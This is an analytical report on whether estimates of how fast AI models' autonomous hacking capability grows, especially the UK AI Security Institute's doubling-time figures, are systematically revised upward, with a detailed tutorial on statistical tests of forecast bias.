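# Are forecasts of AI cyber-capability growth systematically revised upward?

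## What is forecast, and what counts as an upward revision

In November 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable AI models, estimated that the length of the hacking tasks these models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

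Readers may ignore one such revision, but after several they will wonder whether to adjust the next published figure before using it. AISI tracks the pace partly to help governments prepare, so if its estimates predictably understate that pace, plans based on them will come late. Whether they do depends on what kind of statement AISI changed, and most news coverage was imprecise about that.

### Four kinds of statement

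Help Net Security ran its story under the headline *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* described progress as "faster than expected". AISI had changed its doubling time once, between November and February. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported two upward revisions in a few months because it also counted a pair of new test results. AISI wrote that it could not yet tell whether those results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend, and it did not replace its 4.7-month estimate.

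A *measurement* records how a model did on a given test at a given time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a complete multi-step attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer of the two OpenAI models succeeded in all 12 runs with its cyber safeguards off. Later results will not change that measurement, and it contains no growth rate. Constantin also quoted AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He was openly admitting surprise, but nobody can score his remark as a forecast because "a lot longer" doesn't specify a date.

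A *trend estimate* is the growth rate that an analyst gets by fitting a curve to past results. AISI's figures of eight months and 4.7 months are both trend estimates. The institute fits an exponential curve to the results of the models that were most capable at each point in time.

A *forecast* is a dated statement about a value or event that is still in the future. For example, Peters, a software engineer, ran a self-funded study of hacking tasks in mid-2025, when the best models could complete six-minute tasks half the time. Peters estimated that, at the observed pace, models could complete week-long tasks half the time in a little over five years.

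A *threat judgement* concerns harm in the real world. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, considers it highly likely that a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware will hit the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). This is also a forecast because it has a date, but the event depends on who wants to attack and how well the victim is defended, as well as on what AI can do. The evidence is different too, as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects incidents to rise because attackers can now find, at scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. A threat judgement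 can therefore become more pessimistic without any change in how fast models improve.

### Does a new trend estimate mean a revised forecast?

AISI says its fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Taken at its word, AISI was describing results up to November 2025 with the eight-month doubling time and results up to February 2026 with the 4.7-month one, so the change is not a revised forecast. A forecast also needs a starting level, a target date and the assumption that the pace will hold, and whoever makes that assumption is responsible for the error if the pace changes.

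Despite this caveat, it is fair to ask how accurate each published rate would have been if extended forward. AISI itself reported that the two new models had outperformed its old curves, a comparison that only makes sense if the curves are extended beyond the data behind them. Officials who ask how fast capability is growing also presumably want to know about next year. If a rate does badly on this test, the extrapolation was bad, but the rate may still have described the past accurately.

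### How researchers measure a time horizon

AISI estimates how fast the *time horizon* of AI models doubles. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full.

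The METR team put together 170 tasks that take people from seconds (identifying which of four files is a shell script) to many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves. AISI relies much more on estimates. It timed experts on a little over a third of its hacking tasks and asked experts to estimate the length of the rest.

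Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI model about eight times on each of the same tasks and marked every run as a success or a failure.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a curve to that fall, separately for each model. With $t$ for the length of the task and $p$ for the probability of success, the curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The fit gives two numbers, $h$ and $\beta$. When a task's length $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. For longer tasks the bracket is negative and success is less likely, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability falls. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve equals 0.8. In METR's data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with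 every 207 days for the 50% horizons.

AISI mainly reports the 80% version. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This estimate applies to AISI's own set-up, which limits how much text a model may process and produce per task, and only to tasks similar to those in its suite.

The 16 minutes refer to how long a task takes a human. One of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but that is how long the model ran, and a time horizon can't be inferred from it. A model's time horizon also depends on the type of task. METR (2026) cautioned that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

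### From horizons to a doubling time

Each model now has a horizon and a release date. Plot the logarithm of the horizon against the date, and steady exponential growth shows up as a straight line. If that line rises by one doubling every $d$ months, then $d$ is the doubling time, and over a year the horizon grows by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

METR's estimated doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) corresponds to roughly 3.4-fold growth a year, with a range of 2.9 to 4.6. AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

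Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that release dates play no part in fitting the horizons, so METR's method does not build in the exponential growth it found. They are less satisfied with human task time as a scale for measuring AI progress. When they refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Part of a period of fast growth on the chart may come from models passing through this range. Their data cover software tasks, so we cannot tell from them whether hacking tasks have a similar range.

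The slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon, because an error in the human timings tends to shift all the models' horizons in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

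Suppose the best model today has a horizon of one hour, and we want to forecast the best model's horizon in 12 months. A doubling time of 12 months gives a forecast of two hours, while a doubling time of 6 months gives four. An analyst who shortens the estimated doubling time from 12 months to 6 has revised the trend estimate upward, which doubles the forecast for anyone extending the trend. The forecast can also change when the doubling time doesn't. If a retest puts today's horizon at an hour and a half, the 12-month doubling time gives a forecast of three hours.

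Real extrapolations are more sensitive to their assumptions than this. Peters, for example, gave a rounded doubling time of five months. Going from six minutes to a calendar week of 168 hours takes 10.7 doublings, or about four and a half years at exactly five months each, so the "little over five" must rest on a slightly slower rate. If "a week" means 40 working hours, the date comes almost a year sooner. Kwa and colleagues estimated when a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, but if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, it could be 2027 or even late 2026. Both estimates used the same dataset, and they differed by about two years because they extended trends from different periods. The researchers also warned that most of their uncertainty came from two things outside the calculation, future changes in the trend and whether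 the tasks resemble real work.

### What counts as an upward revision

A *revision* is the change between two successive forecasts of the same target, or between two successive estimates of the same trend. It is *upward* if it is towards faster growth, higher capability or an earlier date, so an upward revision to a doubling time makes it shorter.

A later estimate revises an earlier one only if both measure the same thing. Peters published a five-month doubling time for hacking tasks in mid-2025, and AISI estimated eight months that November. But Peters used five sets of short exercises and competition problems and models going back to 2019, while AISI used its own task suite. Listing the two estimates by date would make it look as if the field had revised its estimate of growth downward just before the well-known acceleration. Someone free to choose which published numbers to list could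 show revisions in either direction.

Estimates of past capabilities can also be revised when no forecast has failed and no AI system has improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 existing models on a new task suite. The estimates changed, though most of the new values fell within the old error bars.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who complain that forecasts of AI hacking ability "keep getting revised upward" may have any of three claims in mind:

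- **Forecasts have been too low.** This compares forecasts with what later happened, so it needs dated forecasts whose dates have passed.
- **Revisions have mostly gone up.** This compares forecasts (or trend estimates) with their successors, and one can check it without knowing any outcome.
- **Revisions will predictably go up.** This says that people could have known the direction of the next change in advance, from information they already had.

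Only the claim about predictability amounts to systematic bias in the full sense, and neither of the others establishes it.

The invented forecaster from earlier moved from two hours to four. If the horizon a year later turns out to be three hours, the forecast was revised upward but the latest version was too high. Forecasts that are too low may also share one cause. When a single model leaps ahead, all the forecasts published before its release miss in the same direction, so ten such misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

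A forecaster can revise upward most of the time and still have no bias. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance each quarter that progress will stall. She will lower her forecast by 40 minutes if it stalls and raise it by 10 minutes otherwise. Her average revision is zero (four-fifths of 10 minutes up, one-fifth of 40 minutes down), so nobody can improve on her forecast by guessing which way it will move. Yet four out of five of her revisions go up. If she is right about the odds, she has a 41% chance of making four upward revisions in a row within a year, which would look to an outsider just like the record of a forecaster who never learns from her errors.

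Showing bias therefore requires identifying information that was known at the time but not used. In METR's case, the faster recent trend may be such information. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 207 days for the whole period since 2019, but only 143 days for the models of 2024. If that acceleration was real, an analyst who kept fitting one straight line through all the years could have predicted that nearly every update would shorten the doubling time. The revisions would not have been predictable if the recent points were mostly noise, and the METR team had little confidence in the recent trend because it rested on seven frontier models.

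A forecaster who is convinced that the next revision will be upward should raise the forecast now by the expected change. If that amount is right, later revisions will average zero.

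## How to test whether revisions are biased

The claim that an unbiased forecaster's revisions average zero has a short proof. Write $Y$ for the outcome, $I_t$ for everything the forecaster knows at time $t$, and $F_t$ for her forecast at that time. Her forecast is unbiased if it equals the average outcome to expect given what she knows, $F_t = E[Y \mid I_t]$. Then

$$E[F_{t+1} - F_t \mid I_t] = E\big[E[Y \mid I_{t+1}] \mid I_t\big] - F_t$$

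$$= E[Y \mid I_t] - F_t = 0$$

The second line uses the law of iterated expectations, by which today's best guess of tomorrow's best guess is today's best guess. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

The proof also gives a stronger result. Let $z_t$ be any number the forecaster already knew at time $t$, such as her last revision or last year's growth. Then

$$E[z_t\,(F_{t+1} - F_t)] = 0$$

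so nothing she knew can help predict which way she will move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out that the different tests of the martingale property come from different choices of $z$. Each choice is good at catching some mistakes and blind to others.

The test works only if the forecasts all concern the same outcome and the forecaster is aiming at the average outcome, which is the right target if the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size.

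### A series worked by hand

Suppose a forecaster predicts the score that the best AI model will reach on a test by the end of the year. Her successive forecasts are 40, 46, 51, 58 and 63, and the score turns out to be 70. Her revisions are 6, 5, 7 and 5.

The simplest test sets $z = 1$ and looks at the average revision:

$$F_{t+1} - F_t = \alpha + u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is random noise, and the null hypothesis, the claim under test, is $\alpha = 0$. A positive $\alpha$ means that revisions tend to be upward. The four revisions have an average of 5.75 and a standard deviation of 0.96. Dividing 0.96 by the square root of four gives a standard error of 0.48, a measure of how far such an average would stray by chance. The $t$ statistic is 5.75 divided by 0.48, or about 12. If her revisions came from a bell curve centred on zero, she would get a $t$ that high about once in 1,600 tries.

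A sign test counts upward and downward revisions and ignores their sizes. If up and down are equally likely, the probability of four upward revisions out of four is 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The probability of five out of five is 1/32, or 3.1%. An analyst who decided in advance to look only for upward bias can use a one-sided test, but she still needs at least five revisions to reach significance, even if all of them are upward. If she would also have counted five downward revisions as evidence of bias, the probability doubles and she needs six out of six. The final step from 63 to 70 follows the same algebra as the revisions, so an analyst who waits for the outcome can count it as the fifth upward move.

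The two tests disagree so strongly because the $t$ test uses the sizes of the revisions. They all lie between 5 and 7, so the estimated scatter is tiny, and under a bell curve that narrow a large downward revision is practically impossible. But four revisions are too few to tell whether the bell curve is right. Like the earlier forecaster who allowed for a one-in-five chance of a stall, this one may have faced a rare setback that would have cut her forecast by 23 points, and her revisions average zero once that possibility is included. The sign test is wrong about her too, because it assumes that rises and falls are equally likely, while in a martingale they only have to balance once weighted by size.

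Augenblick and Rabin prove a general version of this. For any series of point forecasts, there are circumstances in which an unbiased forecaster would produce exactly that series with a probability arbitrarily close to one. A single series therefore cannot show that a forecaster is biased unless we also know how large a surprise the forecaster thought possible.

Forecasts published without a range are very hard to test. In the worked example, adding a standard deviation to her first forecast of 40 would be enough. If it had been 15 points, the outcome of 70 would be a two-standard-deviation miss, which is large but not extraordinary. If it had been 5 points, the miss would be six standard deviations, and a miss at least that large has a probability of at most 1 in 36, whatever the shape of the distribution.

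### Regressions on earlier information

With many forecasts and outcomes, an analyst can use richer choices of $z$. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, regressed outcomes on forecasts:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta F + u$$

The joint null hypothesis is that $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is positive, forecasts are too low by the same amount on average, whether they are high or low. If $\beta$ is above 1, the forecaster underestimates high values and overestimates low ones.

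Mincer and Zarnowitz ran the regression on business forecasts of the US economy from 1953 to 1963. One set of forecasts for annual consumer spending averaged 287.6 billion dollars, while actual spending averaged 296.4 billion. This shortfall accounted for 76% of the mean squared error. The most common bias they found was underestimating consumption and gross national product, which both had strong upward trends.

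Rejecting the joint null does not prove bias, however. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that an intercept of zero and a slope of one are sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. The average error is $\alpha + (\beta - 1)E[F]$, and other combinations can also make that zero. With a slope of 0.5, an intercept of 30 and an average forecast of 60, the forecaster is right on average, though her high forecasts are too high and her low ones too low. An analyst who cares only about bias should test the average error itself:

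$$Y - F = \alpha + u$$

with the null $\alpha = 0$. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, did so for professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills between 1981 and 2019. Forecasts made four quarters ahead were too high by 0.70 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.19.

These regressions need outcomes, which may be years away. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test that can start earlier because it uses only the revisions. Writing $r_t$ for the latest revision,

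$$r_t = \alpha + \beta r_{t-1} + u_t$$

and for an unbiased forecaster both coefficients are zero. A positive $\beta$ means that an upward revision tends to bring another one after it, as happens when someone absorbs a piece of news over several rounds instead of all at once. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of 51 tests showed a positive correlation. Successive forecasts of one event can also give a more powerful test than forecasts of many different events, as Nordhaus (1985) argued in an earlier version. The correlation may come from presentation as much as from slow thinking: Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, found a pattern consistent with forecasters who dislike large, rapid changes.

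The worked series has only three pairs of successive revisions (6 then 5, 5 then 7, and 7 then 5), which is far too few for a regression, but it shows how easily one can misread the results. A line fitted through the pairs has a slope of −1, which looks like a forecaster who overshoots and then corrects. If the line is forced through the origin, as the null hypothesis allows, the slope is 0.91. In the first fit, the steady upward revisions show up in the intercept, which is 11.7, so an analyst who reports only the slope will miss the bias that this report is about.

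Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, connected revisions with final errors:

$$Y - F_t = \alpha + \beta\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + u_t$$

The null hypothesis is again that both coefficients are zero. If $\beta$ is positive, forecasts are still too low on average after an upward revision, which means forecasters under-react to news, whereas a negative $\beta$ means they over-react. For average US inflation forecasts between 1969 and 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of 1.23 with a standard error of 0.50, so an upward revision of one percentage point tended to leave the forecast another 1.23 points too low.

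The size of the slope has a meaning as well. Suppose each new forecast gives weight $\lambda$ to the old forecast and $1 - \lambda$ to the fully informed one, $E_t$. Then $F_t = (1-\lambda)E_t + \lambda F_{t-1}$, which rearranges to

$$E_t - F_t = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(F_t - F_{t-1})$$

so $\beta = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. A slope of 1.23 gives $\lambda = 0.55$, meaning that forecasters put more weight on their old view than on the new information.

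The regression result has other possible explanations. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also consider a forecaster who knows everything relevant but whose reputation suffers when she changes her forecast, and her forecasts produce the same result. Averaging across people can also create a slope. If each person sees a different noisy signal, each may sensibly respond with caution, and the average forecast will then move too little even though nobody has made a mistake. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically over-react while the consensus under-reacts. Evidence that the field keeps revising upward therefore doesn't show that any particular forecaster does.

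A significant slope in old data may also do little to improve the next forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite an estimate that correcting consensus forecasts in this way would have reduced their mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its predictions of new data worse. One reason may be that the pattern changes. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, an essay on joint work with the economist Roman Frydman, examined US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021 and concluded that forecasters did not make the same systematic errors over time.

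### Comparing forecasts at several horizons

Someone who forecasts the same event at several dates should do better as the event approaches. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, turned this idea into a family of tests. Let $S$ mark a forecast made a short time before the event and $L$ one made a long time before, let $e$ be the forecast error, and let $d = F_S - F_L$ be the revision between them. For an optimal forecaster,

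$$E[e_S^2] \le E[e_L^2], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(F_S) \ge \mathrm{Var}(F_L), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d) \le 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, d)$$

Each inequality is a null hypothesis, and a clear violation counts against the forecaster. The first means errors shrink as the event gets closer. The second means late forecasts vary more from one event to the next than early ones, because they contain more information. The third limits how much a forecaster can revise without moving towards the truth. If her revisions vary more than this limit allows and she could not have predicted them from the early forecasts, revising has made her forecasts less accurate.

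The invented forecaster passes the first of these easily, since her errors fall from 30 to 24, 19, 12 and 7. Someone can be steadily biased and still improve each time. To catch her, Patton and Timmermann offer a regression of the outcome on the earliest forecast $F_H$ and every revision after it:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_H F_H + \sum_j \beta_j d_j + u$$

with the null that $\alpha$ is zero and every $\beta$ is one. A coefficient above one on a particular revision means that the forecaster should have moved further at that point.

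Patton and Timmermann also show how to run many of the tests before the outcome is known, by using the latest forecast in place of $Y$. This is useful for AI forecasts, most of which concern dates still in the future. But the tests then check only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. Properly updated forecasts of a made-up series unrelated to the real one would also pass.

### Testing probabilities

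Many AI forecasts are probabilities, such as a 30% chance that some event happens by a given date. Probabilities have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, which supplies the missing information about how large a surprise is possible. Augenblick and Rabin use this. For a probability $\pi_t$, they define

$$M = \sum_t (\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t)^2, \qquad R = \pi_0(1-\pi_0) - \pi_T(1-\pi_T)$$

$M$ is the total movement in beliefs and $R$ is the reduction in uncertainty between the first date and the last. The null hypothesis is that $M$ and $R$ are equal on average.

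In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both will be heads, starting at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0 or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty of $0.25 \times 0.75$.

Too much movement suggests that people over-react to news or forget what they knew before, and too little suggests that they under-react. Augenblick and Rabin examined over three thousand forecasters' probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Nordhaus found the opposite for economic forecasts. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people over-reacted to weak evidence and under-reacted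 to strong evidence, which may reconcile the two results.

The movement test can miss steady upward revision, which is a serious gap for this question. A probability that rises towards 100% in small steps adds up to very little movement, because the test squares each change, and no single series can fail the test for moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who wins if he avoids a gaffe until election day. An unbiased observer raises his chances slightly each day he avoids one, and if he wins, all her revisions were upward. They acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one outcome. They also recommend their main test only for collections of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3, which takes at least a dozen resolved questions on average, even if all of them start at 50%.

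### What can go wrong

The most common problem is too few revisions. The table gives the number of upward revisions needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided sign test. The last column gives the chance of detecting a forecaster whose true probability of revising upward is 80%.

| Revisions | Upward revisions needed | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | impossible | – | 0% |
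| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 80% |

Detection is less likely with ten revisions than with eight because the test's threshold must be a whole number of revisions, and the threshold at ten happens to be stricter. Twenty quarterly revisions take five years. Using the sizes of the revisions helps only if one trusts the assumption that they are normally distributed. An 80% chance of detection then takes roughly $6.2\,(\sigma/b)^2$ revisions, where $b$ is the average bias and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the revisions. If the bias is half the standard deviation, that is about 25 revisions.

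An obvious remedy is to combine forecasts of different events, and Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered how far this can go. In AI, though, one model release may push dozens of forecasts up in the same week. If $n$ revisions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information about the average as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

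independent ones. Thirty forecasters whose revisions have a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2. It is safer to average all the revisions that follow one release and count them as a single observation.

Publication can create a bias that the estimates don't have. Imagine an institute that re-estimates a trend every quarter. Its estimates are as likely to fall as to rise, but it publishes only when the new figure is well above the last published one. Readers will see only upward revisions, and when the estimate falls, they will go on quoting a figure that the institute's own staff no longer believe. Irregular publication is a problem when the size or direction of the change determines whether the new estimate is published. It does no harm if its timing is unrelated to the result, because the martingale property also holds for forecasts that we see only occasionally.

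Some forecasters would rather err in one direction than the other, a preference statisticians call *asymmetric loss*. Suppose an agency loses three times as much credibility for each point by which it overestimates a danger as for each point by which it underestimates it. Its best forecast is then the 25th percentile of its probability distribution rather than the average, so the outcome will exceed the forecast three times out of four.

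If an agency forecasts the 25th percentile because it considers overestimates worse than underestimates, its revisions will be biased as well as its errors. On a bell curve, the 25th percentile lies 0.67 standard deviations below the average. The agency's forecast is therefore about 10 points below the average when the standard deviation is 15 points, and about 3.4 points below when it has shrunk to 5. The forecast rises by almost 7 points as the date approaches, even if the average stays the same. Anyone who knows the agency's preferences can predict this rise and should correct for it, but the agency has not overlooked any information. If an agency would rather raise a false alarm than miss a danger, its forecasts will tend to fall instead. Some asymmetric loss functions do not have this effect, because they belong to a class described by Patton and Timmermann for which the average is still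 the best forecast.

The choice of unit matters because averaging doubling times gives a different result from averaging growth rates. A doubling time of $d$ months means $12/d$ doublings a year. If a forecaster thinks the doubling time is equally likely to be four months or eight, the average doubling time is six months, which corresponds to two doublings a year. But the two possible growth rates are 3 and 1.5 doublings a year, and their average of 2.25 corresponds to a doubling time of 5.3 months.

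If she reports six months, her next revision averages zero in months but a quarter of a doubling per year upward as a growth rate. If she reports 5.3 months, her revisions average zero as growth rates, but her doubling time lengthens by two-thirds of a month on average. The same forecaster can therefore look biased towards faster or slower progress depending on which unit an analyst averages. Using logarithms avoids this conflict, because the log of the growth rate is a constant minus the log of the doubling time, so revisions that average zero in one also average zero in the other. Analysts should choose the unit before looking at the revisions.

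Finally, a re-estimated trend isn't quite a forecast, and part of the change between two estimates may be the correction of measurement error. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, studied the same problem in preliminary figures for US gross national product, whose errors they found to be large. One can regress the revision on the first estimate:

$$\text{revision} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{first estimate} + u$$

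If the first estimate was the best possible given the available information, both coefficients are zero. If it contained random noise, $\beta$ is negative, because unusually high estimates tend to be revised down.

### When the trend changes without warning

Unbiased forecasts can also produce a long run of upward revisions, and this explanation is hard to rule out. If progress speeds up and the change isn't immediately apparent, a rational forecaster will need time to be sure of it and will revise upward repeatedly in the meantime.

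*Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* (Lewis, 1989) makes this argument about the US dollar. In the early 1980s currency traders kept underestimating the dollar's strength, and some economists concluded that the market was irrational. Lewis pointed to an increase in US demand for money around the autumn of 1981 that surprised even the Federal Reserve. She modelled traders who were unsure whether conditions had changed and who updated the odds by Bayes' rule. Until they had ruled out the old conditions, their forecasts were a blend of old and new, and so erred in the same direction on average. With conservative assumptions, the model accounted for about half of the underestimation.

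For example, suppose a capability has been growing by one doubling a year, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has just risen to two. Each quarter she gets a reading of the annual pace, whose random error has a standard deviation of one doubling. Suppose also that the pace really has risen and, for simplicity, that every reading is exactly two. Such a reading is 1.65 times as likely under the new pace as under the old, so each one multiplies her odds that the pace has risen by 1.65. As she learns, her probability-weighted estimate of the pace rises over five quarters from 1.10 doublings a year to 1.15, 1.23, 1.33, 1.45 and 1.58.

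All five of her revisions were upward, which is enough to indicate bias under the sign test, even though she followed Bayes' rule throughout. The martingale property still holds, because it concerns the average over all possible outcomes. She had given a 90% chance that the pace had not changed, in which case her estimate would eventually have fallen from 1.10 to 1.00. That 90% chance of a 0.10 fall exactly balances the 10% chance of a 0.90 rise. But people study forecasters of a technology because it sped up, so they see only the case in which all the revisions are upward.

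Farmer and colleagues point out that the standard tests assume forecasters know the true model of the world, including its parameters, so failing a test may only show that the forecasters were still learning that model. They simulated forecasters who used Bayes' rule to learn about interest rates and economic growth from real US data. The simulated forecasts had the main failures that economists have found in professional forecasts, including bias and under-reaction. These forecasters learned about long-run behaviour so slowly that they were still far from the truth after 70 years. Forecasters whose initial beliefs happened to be centred on the truth did not fail the tests.

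Farmer and colleagues show that rational learning could explain the failures, but their result is weaker evidence that it did. They searched for the initial beliefs that best reproduced the failures, then argued that these beliefs were reasonable for someone in 1951. A researcher with enough freedom to choose initial beliefs can make many errors look rational. The argument also depends on the subject being forecast, because they found that people learn quickly about patterns that repeat often.

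### Looking for the break

If a change in trend is the excuse, an analyst can at least check whether and when the trend changed. One way is to fit the trend to the data up to some date, predict the next point, record the error and repeat with that point included. Each error is then divided by its expected size, which gives a *recursive residual*:

$$w_t = \frac{y_t - \hat{y}_{t \mid t-1}}{\sqrt{1 + h_t}}$$

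Here $y_t$ is the new data point, $\hat{y}_{t \mid t-1}$ is the prediction from earlier points only, and $h_t$ allows for the uncertainty in the fitted line, which is greatest when there are few points. If the trend is constant, the residuals scatter evenly around zero, so their running total has no steady upward or downward drift. After an acceleration, the residuals are mostly positive and the total starts to rise.

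A structural-break test compares one line fitted to all the data with two lines, one fitted before a given date and one after. The null hypothesis is that the slope is the same in both periods. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the strongest evidence of a break needs a stricter significance threshold than one who chose the date in advance.

These methods are most useful alongside the forecaster's own errors. If her forecasts were already too low while the recursive residuals still scattered around zero, a later break doesn't explain those errors, because a simple line fitted to the same data was doing better. If her errors began only at the break, the test is whether she adapted as fast as a sensible learner would have. Forecasting methods can also allow for breaks from the start. *Learning, forecasting and structural breaks* describes a Bayesian method that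 allows for a break before the next observation and estimates when the latest break occurred.

Neither method can show whether anyone should have seen the break coming. It is also hard with either method to distinguish a sudden jump in the growth rate from a gradual acceleration, which a forecaster could have noticed and allowed for, especially when there are only a handful of points after the break. A harder test set can also bend the line even if the models' rate of progress hasn't changed. AISI's doubling time has changed only once, which isn't enough to establish even the direction of a typical revision.

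Repeated breaks would be stronger evidence of bias. In the example above, the forecaster's 10% was a reasonable guess for someone who had never seen the pace change. After two unexpected accelerations, she has evidence about how often such changes happen and in which direction. If she still says 10% before a third, she has ignored that evidence, and the upward revisions that follow were partly predictable.

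## Doubling-time estimates for AI cyber capability

Two research efforts have revised their published doubling times for hacking tasks, one towards faster growth and the other towards slower growth. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of eight months, which the institute later shortened to 4.7 months. The other effort began as Peters's self-funded study and continued at Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. Its doubling time for the period since 2019 rose from about 5 months to 9.8 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

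| Estimate | Date | Period covered | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Uncertainty or fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | July 2025 | Nov 2019 to June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3-fold | $R^2$ of 0.94, no interval |
| AISI, first | Nov 2025 | early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold | "estimated upper bound" |
| AISI, second | Feb 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 4.1 to 5.0 if any one model is left out |
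| Lyptus, long period | 2026 | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | newest two models above the line |
| Lyptus, short period | 2026 | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | newest two models above the line |

AISI made its second estimate internally in February 2026 and published it that May, together with the results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Did AISI estimate the same trend twice?

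The eight-month figure came with a chart of the length of hacking tasks that models could complete half the time. AISI put that length at under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. The 4.7-month figure is based on an 80% success rate and covers the period from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) came out.

The change in success rate doesn't matter here, because in November AISI had found eight months at both 50% and 80%.

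The task timings could matter. AISI's first chart relied on experts' estimates of how long each task takes, whereas by May the institute was also using timed attempts. A uniform error would leave the doubling time unchanged, so new timings matter only if the experts had misjudged long tasks by a different factor from short ones. Suppose the true time $T$ depends on the estimated time $t$ like this:

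$$\log T = a + k \log t$$

Correcting the times then divides the doubling time by $k$. Reducing the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 would require a $k$ of 1.7. Two tasks that the experts estimated at ten minutes and one hour would then have to differ in actual length by a factor of 21 instead of 6. New timings might explain some of the change, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

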